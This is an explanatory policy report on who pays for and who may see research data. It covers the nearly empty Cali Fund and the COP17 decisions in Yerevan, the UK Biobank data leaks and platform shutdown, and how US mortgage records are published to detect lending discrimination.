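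The UN hoped to raise between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. If contributors gave 0.1% of their revenue, raising $1 billion would require combined yearly sales of $1 trillion. Raising $10 billion would require $10 trillion, several times the yearly sales of the global pharmaceutical industry. The UK BioIndustry Association, a trade body, called the expectations "unrealistically high", which is probably true of the higher figure.

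### What came in, and why most companies have not paid

The first contribution, $1,000, came on 19 November 2025, nine months after the launch, from TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation, as Carbon Brief's *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025) reported. The company was too small to meet the thresholds. Its chief executive, Paul Oldham, whose research had helped to identify the sectors that should pay, intended the payment as an "ice-breaker" for hesitant companies. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, had already pledged money but had not yet paid it.

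The British firm Prozomix then paid $5,000 and the Belgian firm E-BIOM paid $1,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two other companies had pledged a further $3,571.

Companies hold back from paying partly because their competitors might not pay. If the drug maker in the table pays $2 million and its rival pays nothing, the rival has $2 million more to spend on research. Governments could remove this disadvantage by requiring or rewarding payment. But Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet, told the news agency AFP that no country had a law to encourage contributions or was discussing one.

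Companies also fear paying twice. The Convention's members kept their own powers over genetic resources, so a company that has paid the Cali Fund may still owe money under national law. Since 2015, for example, Brazil has charged companies 1% of the net revenue from products that use its genetic heritage, which Brazilian law defines as a kind of information. The fund's designers planned to give contributors a certificate, but companies want to know whether national authorities will accept it. They also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money.

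The pharmaceutical industry objects to the fund's design. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) describes a submission in which the industry's international federation called the rates "premature" and "commercially unrealistic". The federation wanted companies to choose their own amounts and asked for a guarantee that contributions would remain voluntary. Bayer, the German drug and seed company, complained of extra obligations and uncertainties, and said the expected contributions did not match the commercial value of the public data.

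The worries about competitors and double payment are reasonable. The complaint about the rates does much less to explain why large companies haven't paid, because the rates are only indicative. A company that thinks $2 million is too much could send $200,000, but no large company has sent even that. A guarantee that payment will stay voluntary would make the problem with competitors permanent. Siva Thambisetty, who teaches law at the London School of Economics, told Carbon Brief that the industry's objections would be more credible if its associations encouraged large firms to start contributing.

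### The Yerevan conference

Members of the Convention discussed the fund again in October 2026, at a conference in Yerevan, Armenia. Near the end, the conference's president invited ministers to a consultation on the points still in dispute. The invitation, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, contained two general questions. The first was whether the fund should start operating immediately or wait until its rules were more refined. The second was how to bring the fund's memorandum of understanding closer to the principles of benefit-sharing. The options were for the fund's committee to revise the memorandum for signature as soon as it was ready, or for the conference to lead a legal process ending in 2028.

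Another dispute was whether companies could base their contributions only on products that use sequences. If such products brought in $200 million of the drug maker's $2 billion in sales, it would owe $200,000 under the revenue rate instead of $2 million. One option in the texts for a preparatory meeting in August would have allowed this narrower base, while a rival option rejected it as impractical.

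The president then submitted a draft decision, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, which started some parts of the system and postponed others. Its main terms were:

- **Rates.** The 1% and 0.1% rates stay, and a later meeting considers a study of them.
- **Products.** Governments, companies and others submit their views on calculating contributions by product. The Convention's staff commission a study, and the next conference takes up the question in 2028.
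- **Certificates.** The fund's committee can issue yearly certificates for the time being, but only for payments of money. Governments still have to work out what legal effect a certificate has.
- **Spending.** The fund can distribute money before the 2028 conference adopts a formula only if it has reached $150 million.
- **Working group.** If there is money for it, a new group open to all governments develops the mechanism further and makes recommendations in 2028.

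Countries approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis from a German political foundation, says the president adopted compromise proposals to applause after nobody objected. Delegates may have changed details of the draft on genetic sequences before adopting it.

The spending condition matters most in practice, because $150 million is about 21,000 times what the fund had received. But one year's contributions from Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer at the revenue rate would cover it, since the two companies had combined sales of about $152 billion in 2024.

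The draft specified how to divide the first $150 million. Developing countries and former communist economies would get $75 million. Of that, $15 million would go out in equal shares, $7.5 million would favour poorer countries, and $52.5 million would follow an index of each country's biodiversity. The other $75 million would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, with $7.5 million of it reserved for those in developed countries. The formula does not depend on whose sequences companies used. A country whose fungus led to a billion-dollar drug would get no more than another with the same income and biodiversity whose fungi nobody had sequenced.

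Indigenous representatives got part of what they wanted. In August, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity had complained in *Digital Sequence Information on genetic resources* (2026) that a draft method for reviewing the fund left out direct payments to communities. The president's draft allows direct payments through institutions that the communities choose. But the payments must comply with national law, which may let a hostile government block them.

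An Lambrechts of Greenpeace told Sherrington and Healy that "voluntary contributions are simply not delivering", but the president's draft contained no duty to pay. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned in Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the mechanism must not become another way to extract genetic resources without consent or fair benefit-sharing. The CBD's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding from sources other than the Cali Fund, which it did not mention.

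### Free access against tracking and charges

Separating payment from access keeps the databases open. A doctoral student in Nairobi can search GenBank on the same terms as the drug company Regeneron, and neither has to find out which country each result came from. Williams's study of Celera suggests that restrictions on gene data can hold back research even when academics pay nothing.

But the separation also leaves companies with little reason to pay. The World Health Organization (WHO) has had more success with influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with an agreement under which companies that use its network of flu laboratories together pay about $28 million a year. Unlike the people who download sequences from GenBank, those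 companies need the network's viruses and are few enough for WHO to know who they are.

Some critics would therefore like to track the use of sequences. John and Chandrashekar (2026), in *CBD COP17*, cite a warning from Third World Network that people can download sequences anonymously and turn them into products, often without the consent of the countries of origin. Databases could start by requiring users to log in. GISAID, a database of flu and coronavirus genomes, makes users identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data. These terms reassured some laboratories that might otherwise have kept their sequences private. A country that knew who had downloaded a sequence could at least ask what they had done with it, and a database's operators could charge users they knew to be companies.

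Many scientists oppose this. In 2021, hundreds signed a letter urging colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in fully open databases, because GISAID's users can't pass the data on freely. Tracking also suits biologists' work poorly. Suppose a researcher compares one gene across 5,000 species from 100 countries, and each country's terms take a day to read and accept. The paperwork would take 100 working days, or about five months. Partly for reasons like these, Amber Hartman Scholz and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2022 for keeping access open and collecting payment through a multilateral system.

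It would also be hard to decide which country to pay. The same bacterium may live in forty countries, and many older records don't specify where the sample came from. The developers of a model like Evo 2 would have to divide the credit among more than 128,000 genomes. Tracking also can't cover copies that companies have already downloaded. And if only some countries charged, companies could look for a similar gene from a country that didn't, just as Regeneron could have used an older strain of Ebola.

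The Indigenous forum's proposal is more modest, because it concerns only who may put a sequence into a database. The forum argues that a company that collects a plant under a contract with a community has no right to publish the plant's sequence unless the community has agreed. A database could check for this agreement once, when it receives the sequence, and require nothing of the people who download it. The forum accepts that scientific knowledge should be "as open as possible", but it wants exceptions for knowledge such as the sacred and secret. Checking sequences on submission seems a better way to protect communities than tracking downloads, but it can't do much about sequences that are already public, and it raises no money.

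Another idea, "bounded openness", would leave the data free but make companies pay a royalty if they sell a successful patented product, to be shared among the countries where the species lives. Mongabay's *UN biodiversity Decision 16/2 is unencumbered by economic thinking* (2025) gives an economist's case for adding this to the Cali mechanism. Companies would pay only when they had made money from nature, which answers part of Bayer's complaint.

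But charging by product requires knowing which products used sequences, and only the company knows this unless use is tracked. Governments have also not agreed on what counts as "indirect" use. For example, it might or might not include a drug that a chemist designs with an AI model trained on millions of public sequences. Charging a company on its whole business avoids this question, but a firm that uses sequences for one product in ten then pays as much as a firm of the same size that uses them for all its products.

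The simplest remedy would be to keep the databases free and make the contribution compulsory. Governments could collect it like other taxes, without knowing who downloaded what. Decision 16/2 already invites them to pass laws that encourage payment. But a government that acted alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage, and the United States, with its large drug and biotechnology industries, is not a party to the Convention.

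The 2028 conference is due to review how well the mechanism works. Under the proposed method, poor results would not count as a design flaw if certain conditions were missing, including a "commercially viable business case" for contributing. Reviewers could therefore find the fund nearly empty, conclude that companies had no good reason to pay, and still not recommend changing the rules.

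## UK Biobank: open medical research and exposed records

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers. Unlike GenBank, where anyone can take a gene sequence without logging in, it has always required researchers to apply with a health project and their institutions to sign a contract. From 2012 to 2024, it sent approved researchers copies of the data to keep on their own computers. Some researchers later put records on public websites by accident, and in April 2026 sellers in China offered records on a shopping site. UK Biobank shut its research platform that month and was still working on a staged reopening in late November.

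### The resource and its uses

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Rory Collins, its chief executive and a volunteer himself, says they gave blood and urine samples, answered questionnaires, had their blood pressure and grip strength measured, and had their brains and bodies scanned. Laboratories have analysed their genes and the proteins in their blood. The NHS, Britain's public health service, adds records of hospital visits and cancers.

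The volunteers agreed that researchers anywhere, in universities or companies, could use their data for health research in the public interest, according to an Oversight Committee report published by UK Biobank (2026). This broad consent covers much more than the diabetes study that the Havasupai thought they were joining.

More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used UK Biobank data, producing over 18,000 papers, according to Rocher and Morley's editorial *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* in the medical journal *BMJ*. In 2023 the count was just over 9,000 papers, according to *World’s largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*, an announcement by UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

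Some discoveries need hundreds of thousands of participants. In 2021 a team led by the drug company Regeneron compared the genes and weight of about 640,000 people, most of them UK Biobank volunteers. About 4 in 10,000 had a variant that disabled one copy of the GPR75 gene, and they had roughly half the usual odds of obesity. A study of 5,000 people would probably have included about two carriers, too few to detect the link.

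Other discoveries came from outside researchers with new questions. Between 2013 and 2016, more than 100,000 volunteers wore a motion sensor on the wrist for a week, mainly for research on exercise. In 2023 Ann-Kathrin Schalkamp and colleagues at Cardiff University used the recordings to identify people who would be diagnosed with Parkinson's disease up to seven years later. This is a better argument for wide access than Regeneron's work, because Regeneron had led the gene sequencing and might well have got the data under much stricter rules.

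### How de-identification works and how it fails

UK Biobank removes identifying details before any researcher sees the data. The process has four main parts:

1. Staff take out names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers, and store them separately.
2. They replace each person's identity with a code number. The code numbers differ between research projects, so two teams can't simply merge their files.
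3. They leave out details that could point to one person, such as rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes.
4. They make other details less exact. A researcher who needs home locations gets a square one kilometre wide, or ten kilometres wide in sparsely populated areas. Software blurs the faces in brain scans.

UK Biobank makes some data less exact, as US regulators do with public mortgage records, but this can ruin some research. A team studying air pollution, for example, may need to know which street a volunteer lives on. UK Biobank can give the team more exact locations under separate code numbers, with no link to the main file. The team calculates each volunteer's exposure, and UK Biobank removes any unique figures before adding the rest to the main file.

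The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls data like these "pseudonymised". They aren't anonymous, because UK Biobank can still match a code number to a name. Outsiders don't have the key that links the two, but they can sometimes re-identify a person by searching for records that fit a few facts they already know. If only one record fits, they can read everything else in it.

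Suppose someone wants to find a particular woman in a file of all 500,000 volunteers and knows she took part. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half the volunteers are women, that their birthdays are spread evenly over thirty years, and that everyone had exactly one operation in the last ten years, on a random date.

| What the searcher knows | Other volunteers who still match |
| --- | --- |
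| Sex | about 250,000 |
| Sex, and month and year of birth | about 693 |
| The same, and the month of her operation | about 6 |
| The same, and the exact date of her operation | about 0.2 |

With an average of 0.2 other matches, the woman's record would be the only one left in about five cases out of six. Real operations aren't spread so evenly, but if surgeons operated only on the 2,500 or so working days in the decade, hers would still be the only one left in about three cases out of four.

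medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), a post from a group that campaigns for medical privacy, puts the danger more strongly: anyone who knows "anything about someone" can read off the rest of that person's record. That is an exaggeration, as the first two rows of the table show. But sex, birth month and the date of an operation are not obscure facts. A former husband would probably know all three, and so might an employer.

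A match is much less reliable if the searcher doesn't know whether the woman took part. Suppose one in fifty people of the right age did. Then about ten women in the country share her birth month and operation date, and a single match in the file could be any of them, so the searcher would be right only about one time in ten. But if the file also shows a region where one person in fifty lives, that rules out most of the other nine, and the match is probably correct.

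Organisations that release data have often argued that a sample protects people because nobody can be sure who is in it. Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye tested this argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019). Their statistical model uses a sample to estimate how common each combination of facts is, and then how likely a match is to be the right person in the whole population. Rocher and Morley summarise the science as showing that records with common demographic and health details are often unique, even in an incomplete dataset.

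Almost everyone's genetic sequence is unique, but UK Biobank considers the practical risk of identification small, because someone trying to identify a volunteer would need another sequence labelled with that person's name. Some people upload their genetic data to family history websites, and UK Biobank advises its volunteers to be careful about joining other large genetic databases.

### Medical records on GitHub

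Scientific journals increasingly want researchers to publish the code behind their results so that others can check the methods. Many researchers put it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. If they keep medical records in the same folder as the code and upload the whole folder, the records go online too. UK Biobank first found this happening in 2022 and says on its data security page that the problem grew during 2025.

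UK Biobank had to send at least 80 legal notices to get such data removed. *The Guardian* reported in March 2026 that one file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. The researchers exposed participants' records while trying to be open about their methods.

This conflict is mostly avoidable. Other scientists can read the code without the records and test it on invented patient data. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results can apply to UK Biobank for the real data. UK Biobank now requires security training, makes researchers check their code with a tool before publishing it, and searches code websites every day. It also suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless with the data.

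*The Guardian* also tested whether the records were anonymous. With a volunteer's consent, the newspaper found her record using two easily known facts. Collins (2026) told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the woman had supplied the matching facts herself. He wrote that UK Biobank had seen no evidence in 14 years of anyone being "unwillingly identified", and that the volunteer planned to stay in the study.

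Rocher and Morley replied in the *BMJ* that UK Biobank was playing down the exposure. They pointed out that data can be personal under British law even if an organisation calls them de-identified. Under the ICO's guidance, data are personal if someone could re-identify them with public sources and ordinary investigative techniques.

Rocher and Morley make the stronger case. The volunteer agreed to help with the test, but other people could have known the same facts without asking her. Collins's claim about the past 14 years is also weaker than it sounds, because someone who looks up a neighbour's diagnoses has no reason to tell UK Biobank. Still, one successful test can't show how often a search would work, and nobody has produced a case of a volunteer harmed in this way. The Oversight Committee later conceded that research on the risk lacked "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". It proposed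 a new study that would consider the latest AI models and volunteers' social media posts.

### Records for sale in China

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling volunteers' data on Xianyu, the Alibaba group's consumer marketplace. On the same day, Rocher and Morley (2026) summarised their editorial online in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

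Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three seemed to offer records of individual people. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee gives this account of them:

- **Second Xiangya Hospital.** The listing offered tables on all 500,000 volunteers, including their diagnoses. UK Biobank contacted the seller as if it wanted to buy, and traced the screenshots it received to a project at the hospital. The project's leader said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put them up for sale.
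- **Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and China-Japan Union Hospital.** The listing advertised code for extracting protein measurements, and its screenshot showed code numbers from a project that the two hospitals shared. The project's leader contacted the seller and found that the dataset on offer was a different one. UK Biobank traced that dataset to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June nobody had explained how the screenshot had got into the listing.
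- **Tongji Hospital.** This listing gave few details, so UK Biobank had a contractor obtain part of the data, which matched a project at Tongji. The project's leader said that a temporary employee had exported the data through a registered researcher's account.

UK Biobank could trace the data because each project has its own code numbers. It banned the four hospitals named in bold, although it may reconsider the two in the shared project. Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. A second anonymous email, on 25 April, accused a Chinese training company called MUMDATA of using volunteers' records. UK Biobank couldn't link the sample it received to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to Soochow University.

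The Committee believes that nobody bought data through the listings, but this is hard to know. UK Biobank's own contractor obtained at least one dataset from a seller, and another customer could have done the same. UK Biobank's monitoring had not picked up any of the listings before the email arrived. The Committee also admits that it relied heavily on what the hospitals said and could do little to check it. The Committee was not fully independent, since its members were three trustees and two outside members of an existing UK Biobank committee, along with a security expert (UK Biobank, 2026).

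The sellers exploited a gap that UK Biobank knew about. From August 2024, most researchers had to analyse the data on its online platform, where they could not download the original files. But they still needed to download their results, and no one checked what those contained. A user could copy patients' records into a new table, change it a little and download it as if it were a result.

medConfidential, in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), had noted in March that the platform seemed to lack such checks. In fact, UK Biobank had agreed with the NHS and the government in 2025 that it would not put family doctors' records on the platform until it could check what researchers took out. It is difficult to see why hospital diagnoses could do without the same protection in the meantime.

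### Checking what leaves the platform

Records on a secure research platform stay there, and any file a researcher wants to export goes into a holding area called an airlock. A person or a program checks the file and either releases it or sends it back.

The checker looks first for rows about individuals, then for totals so small that they describe one person. Suppose a table divides 40 patients with a rare disease among five towns, and one town has a single patient. Hiding that number isn't enough, because readers can add up the other four towns and subtract the result from 40. UK Biobank tells researchers who publish such tables to recalculate the total without the hidden patient, or to round the numbers to at least the nearest five.

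Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. Each would handle the files of about 60 researchers a month. If we assume that an employee costs £50,000 a year, the total would be £4 million a year. An automated system looks cheaper, since UK Biobank (2026) values the contract at about £2 million in its tender notice.

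Automating the checks is not easy, though. A list of every volunteer's predicted risk of a heart attack is a research result, but it is also a table about individuals. AI models are even harder to check. A researcher who trains a model on the records will want to export it, and it consists of millions of numbers that look nothing like a medical file. The Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce the records it was trained on. A checker would therefore have to test how the model behaves as well as read the file.

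One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, called the move to the platform the most important change, because the old arrangement depended on trust. The platform still depends partly on trust. According to *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a piece in *Nature*, remote access can't fully prevent misuse by authorised users. They can photograph a screen, for example. At Second Xiangya and Tongji, people apparently got in through a colleague's account. An airlock would have stopped them from exporting a table but not from looking at it. *Nature*'s contributors also want real-time auditing and legal penalties.

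An airlock also cannot protect data that has already been downloaded. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded data between 2012 and 2024. About 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026, and they can keep their copies until they end, the last of them by April 2027. About 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted data from finished projects.

### The closure and what it cost

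UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April 2026, at the government's request, and stopped every analysis that was running. It told more than 28,000 researchers that it expected to reopen the platform in early May, but the platform was still closed in June. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be able to work on the platform but not download results. A small manual checking service would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027.

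UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions for reopening the platform. Outside experts must confirm that it is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each project and institution must have met its obligations, including deleting old data. The last condition gives institutions a strong reason to deal with copies that UK Biobank can't reach itself. Because an institution can mistakenly confirm that it has deleted everything, UK Biobank also plans audits.

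Many users were still asking about a reopening date in mid-September and had none by the end of the month. On 22 October Collins wrote that an independent security company had cleared the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for official approval, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a report by the Chinese news organisation Caixin. *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a University of Manchester notice of 26 November, is the latest sign of progress and invites researchers to a 16 December briefing on the "staged reopening". At the start of December, researchers were therefore at best regaining access in stages.

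Seven months without access for nearly 5,000 monthly users comes to about 35,000 researcher-months. The real loss is smaller, since people could work on other things, but researchers told UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines, conference papers and funding milestones. UK Biobank is extending every project by six months, but that won't help a doctoral student whose grant has run out. Projects with old downloads could presumably continue, so the closure most affected scientists who had moved to the safer system.

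UK Biobank has also stopped taking applications for new projects and, according to its help page, hopes to start again in late 2026. It expects its next data release in the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026). The family doctors' records are on hold until the automatic checks are ready. UK Biobank expects these records to help researchers study dementia, depression and asthma at an earlier stage than hospital records allow.

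Closing the platform was reasonable once UK Biobank knew that people could take the records off it. But most of the harm from the closure came from having no checks ready. If UK Biobank had set up a manual checking service for a few urgent projects in 2024, a seven-month shutdown might have been unnecessary.

### Government guidance and the regulator

UK Biobank is "operationally independent of government", according to a health minister's answer in Parliament, *UK Biobank* (Merron, 2026). But the government has a lot of influence over it, because public bodies help to fund it and supply many of its records. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which tells organisations that hold genomic data and receive government funding how the government expects them to decide who gets access, and by what means. It also covers applications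 from abroad.

According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance centres on the Five Safes, a framework for assessing whether data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. UK Biobank already said that it followed the Five Safes, but for safe outputs it relied on reviewing researchers' publications, by which time the data could already have been copied elsewhere. The framework therefore offers little protection unless somebody checks what an organisation does under each heading. The guidance is also about genomes, whereas the exported files were tables of health data. Researchers have never been able to download UK Biobank's whole genome sequences.

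About one in five successful applications came from China, and British intelligence officials had expressed concern about this in 2025. UK Biobank can't easily inspect a hospital in Changsha or take a seller in Wuhan to court, which is a good reason for stricter checks. A complete ban on applications from China would be difficult to justify because it would shut out many honest researchers, probably including the two who reported the sellers. It also would not have prevented the GitHub exposures, for which UK Biobank suspended an American university.

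UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April, and the regulator asked for more information. On 29 April, the ICO's criminal investigators opened a separate enquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had broken section 170 of the Data Protection Act. That section makes it an offence to obtain or sell personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them. The Oversight Committee's June report mentions no finding against UK Biobank or anyone else. If investigators find an offence, they will still have to reach a suspect who is probably in China.

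### Trust and withdrawal

UK Biobank had agreed with ministers not to tell participants about the listings before a statement in the House of Commons on 23 April, nine days after the first email. In that statement, a minister announced that UK Biobank would stop downloads and review its safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Emails to participants began five days later, and the last letters went out on 7 May. The Committee found that the delay upset participants more than anything else, especially those who had learned about the listings from the news.

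Few volunteers withdrew, however. By 22 May, 276 people had asked about withdrawing and 158 had confirmed it, or roughly one in 2,700 of the about 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact. Earlier reports about insurance companies' use of the data had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about access by Chinese researchers had led to 166. Volunteers had also seen reports in 2024 that a group promoting racist pseudoscience claimed to have the data. Such a group's use of the data could harm a whole ethnic group without identifying anyone.

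People have reacted much more strongly to schemes they never chose to join. Care.data, a planned central database of anonymised records from family doctors in England, would have included patients unless they opted out. About 1.5 million people opted out of wider uses of their data, and the scheme collapsed in 2016. In 2021 the government had to delay a similar scheme after the number of opt-outs almost doubled in a month. Today 5.58% of people in England have opted out.

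The low number of withdrawals from UK Biobank is not very reassuring for the government, which plans a new national service for health data. UK Biobank's volunteers gave up their time to join, and many care about the research. Someone whose records enter a database by default has less reason to stay after reading about a leak.

Rocher and Morley worry that the people who leave won't be typical. Ethnic minorities in Britain are among the least willing to share their data, often because of how they have been treated in the past, and medical AI may work worse for groups that are missing from the data. The effect depends on how many leave. If a minority makes up 10% of patients, and 20% of them opt out compared with 5% of everyone else, their share of the records falls only to about 8.6%. But a study of a rare disease might lose a fifth of its few minority patients, and if the sickest or most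 distrustful are the ones who leave, the remaining records will misrepresent the group.

Volunteers who withdraw completely can have UK Biobank delete their data and destroy their samples, but this does not erase any records that somebody has already copied from GitHub or obtained from a seller on Xianyu.

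## US mortgage records: publishing data to detect racial discrimination

The US government publishes a yearly file of mortgage applications that gives each applicant's race, income and neighbourhood along with the lender's decision, so that anyone can check whether lenders discriminate. Consumer groups that fight discrimination want the government to publish more, whereas the Havasupai and Te Hiku responded to past wrongs by restricting access to their data. The file leaves out credit scores to protect applicants' privacy, which makes it hard to tell discrimination from ordinary caution about risk.

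### From redlining to public loan records

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by the supposed risk of lending there. It coloured the lowest grade red, and Black neighbourhoods nearly always got that grade. Refusing loans to whole areas on such grounds became known as redlining. Historians disagree about how much lenders used these maps. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, also refused to back loans in many Black neighbourhoods. Families who couldn't get a mortgage couldn't build wealth in a house and leave it to their children. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in housing in 1968.

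The ban was hard to enforce because a refused applicant sees only one decision. If a bank turns down a Black couple who earn $60,000, they can't tell whether race mattered unless they know how the bank treated White couples with similar finances. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 was a first step towards such comparisons. It required lenders to disclose at their branches how much they had lent in each area, but not whom they had refused.

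In 1988 *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* found that Atlanta's lenders made five times as many loans in White neighbourhoods as in Black ones with the same incomes. The next year Congress required lenders to report every application, including the ones they refused, with the applicant's race, sex and income. Regulators have published the individual records since 1991. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added many more items, including credit scores, and put the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in charge. Lenders began collecting most of the new items in 2018.

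Searching these records for discrimination is a secondary use, because people give a bank their income to get a loan. Applicants can decline to state their race, but they can't keep their applications out of the file.

### What the bureau publishes

The new items made the file more useful and more revealing, so the bureau had to decide which of them to release. Its guidance, *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (CFPB, 2019), first issued in December 2018, applies a balancing test to each field. The bureau asks whether publishing the field would make it much easier to identify an applicant, or would reveal something harmful or sensitive that isn't already public. If either is true, the bureau weighs the risk against the field's value for the Act's purposes, such as finding discrimination, and then publishes the field, makes it less exact or withholds it.

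- **Published in full:** the lender's name, the census tract (an area of roughly 4,000 people), race, ethnicity, sex, income to the nearest $1,000, the interest rate, the lender's decision and the reasons for any refusal.
- **Made less exact:** the loan amount and property value, each replaced by the middle of a $10,000 range; age, mostly in ten-year bands; and the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments. The bureau gives this ratio exactly from 36% to just under 50%, where many lenders set their limits, and in bands elsewhere.
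- **Withheld:** the address, the dates of the application and decision, the credit score, and the result from any automated system that assessed the application.

Publishing the census tract makes it much easier to identify people, but without it nobody could detect redlining within a county, so the bureau kept it in the public data. The bureau also kept income, though many people consider that private. It withheld the credit score because a low score could embarrass people and attract sellers of fraudulent debt relief. As in the last step of the proportionality test, there is no common unit for weighing the privacy risks against the benefits of publication, and a different regulator could reasonably have decided differently on any of the three.

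Lenders' representatives mostly thought the bureau was publishing too much. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB finalizes off balanced approach to public disclosure of HMDA data* (2019), a post on a law firm's blog, complained that the bureau had ignored valid privacy concerns. Consumer groups wanted credit scores included, perhaps as percentiles. One industry commenter also wanted the scores published, because lenders rely on them heavily.

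### Matching a record to a name

Suppose a 41-year-old Black woman borrows $237,800 from the invented Lakeside Bank to buy a house.

| Field | What the bank reports | What the bureau publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address | 14 Elm Street | only the census tract |
| Income | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| Loan amount | $237,800 | $235,000 |
| Property value | $290,000 | $295,000 |
| Age | 41 | 35 to 44 |
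| Debt-to-income ratio | 33% | 30% to under 36% |
| Credit score | 689 | nothing |

The mortgage file has no names, but many US counties publish property records that show the buyer's name, the address, the lender and the exact loan amount. Before the 2018 changes, the mortgage file gave loan amounts to the nearest $1,000. A neighbour could have looked up the borrower's loan in the county records, then searched the mortgage file for a $238,000 loan from Lakeside in the same tract. There would probably have been only one match, and it would have shown the borrower's income. Federal Reserve researchers found in 2005 that more than 90% of records had a unique combination of lender, tract and amount. In 2017 the economist Anthony Yezer reported matching 72% of one lender's borrowers in a single tract to public records.

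The published figure of $235,000 now covers every loan from $230,000 to just under $240,000. If Lakeside made four such loans in the tract that year, a neighbour picking one at random would have a one in four chance of being right. If it made only one, the rounding would not stop the neighbour from identifying it.

Other fields can also undo some of the protection. The file gives the total debt secured on a home as an exact percentage of its value, 82% in her case. A published value of $295,000 means the house is worth at least $290,000. If she has no second mortgage, the loan must be at least 82% of $290,000, or $237,800, so the range of possible loan amounts shrinks from $10,000 to $2,200. This is an extreme example because her house is at the very bottom of its price range. The CFPB recognised the problem but expected that searchers often wouldn't know whether a borrower had a second mortgage.

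Applicants whom a lender refused are much safer from re-identification, since a loan that was never made doesn't appear in county records. The bureau also knew of no case since 1991 of anyone re-identifying the data to harm a borrower, though this is only weak evidence of safety because, as with UK Biobank, victims might never find out. But a neighbour who identified a borrower would learn about her income and debts, not her diagnoses, and the case for publication doesn't require zero risk.

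### The Markup's analysis

The 2018 changes let journalists compare applicants with similar debts for the first time. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) explains how The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, did this with the 2019 file, which held more than 17 million applications from over 5,500 lenders. The Markup kept only the 2,433,071 applications in which people sought an ordinary mortgage, without government insurance, to buy a home to live in, and the lender either made or refused the loan.

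The Markup then used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor affects the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. The model included 17 factors, among them race, income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and the size of the lender. A debt-to-income ratio of 50% or more was the strongest predictor of refusal. The odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for White applicants similar on the other factors. The odds were 1.7 times as high for Native Americans, 1.5 times for Asians and Pacific Islanders, and 1.4 times for Latinos.

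The Markup described these results as how many "times as likely" lenders were to refuse each group, which slightly overstates the differences. If lenders refuse 10% of White applicants, the odds of refusal are 10 to 90. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 18 to 90, or a refusal rate of about 16.7% for similar Black applicants. That rate is 1.67 times the rate for White applicants, which is still a large gap.

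A simpler comparison also showed that, at most levels of debt, lenders were less likely to approve Black applicants who earned at least $100,000 than White applicants who earned less. The gaps varied by place. In Chicago, the odds of denial were 2.5 times as high for Black applicants as for White applicants.

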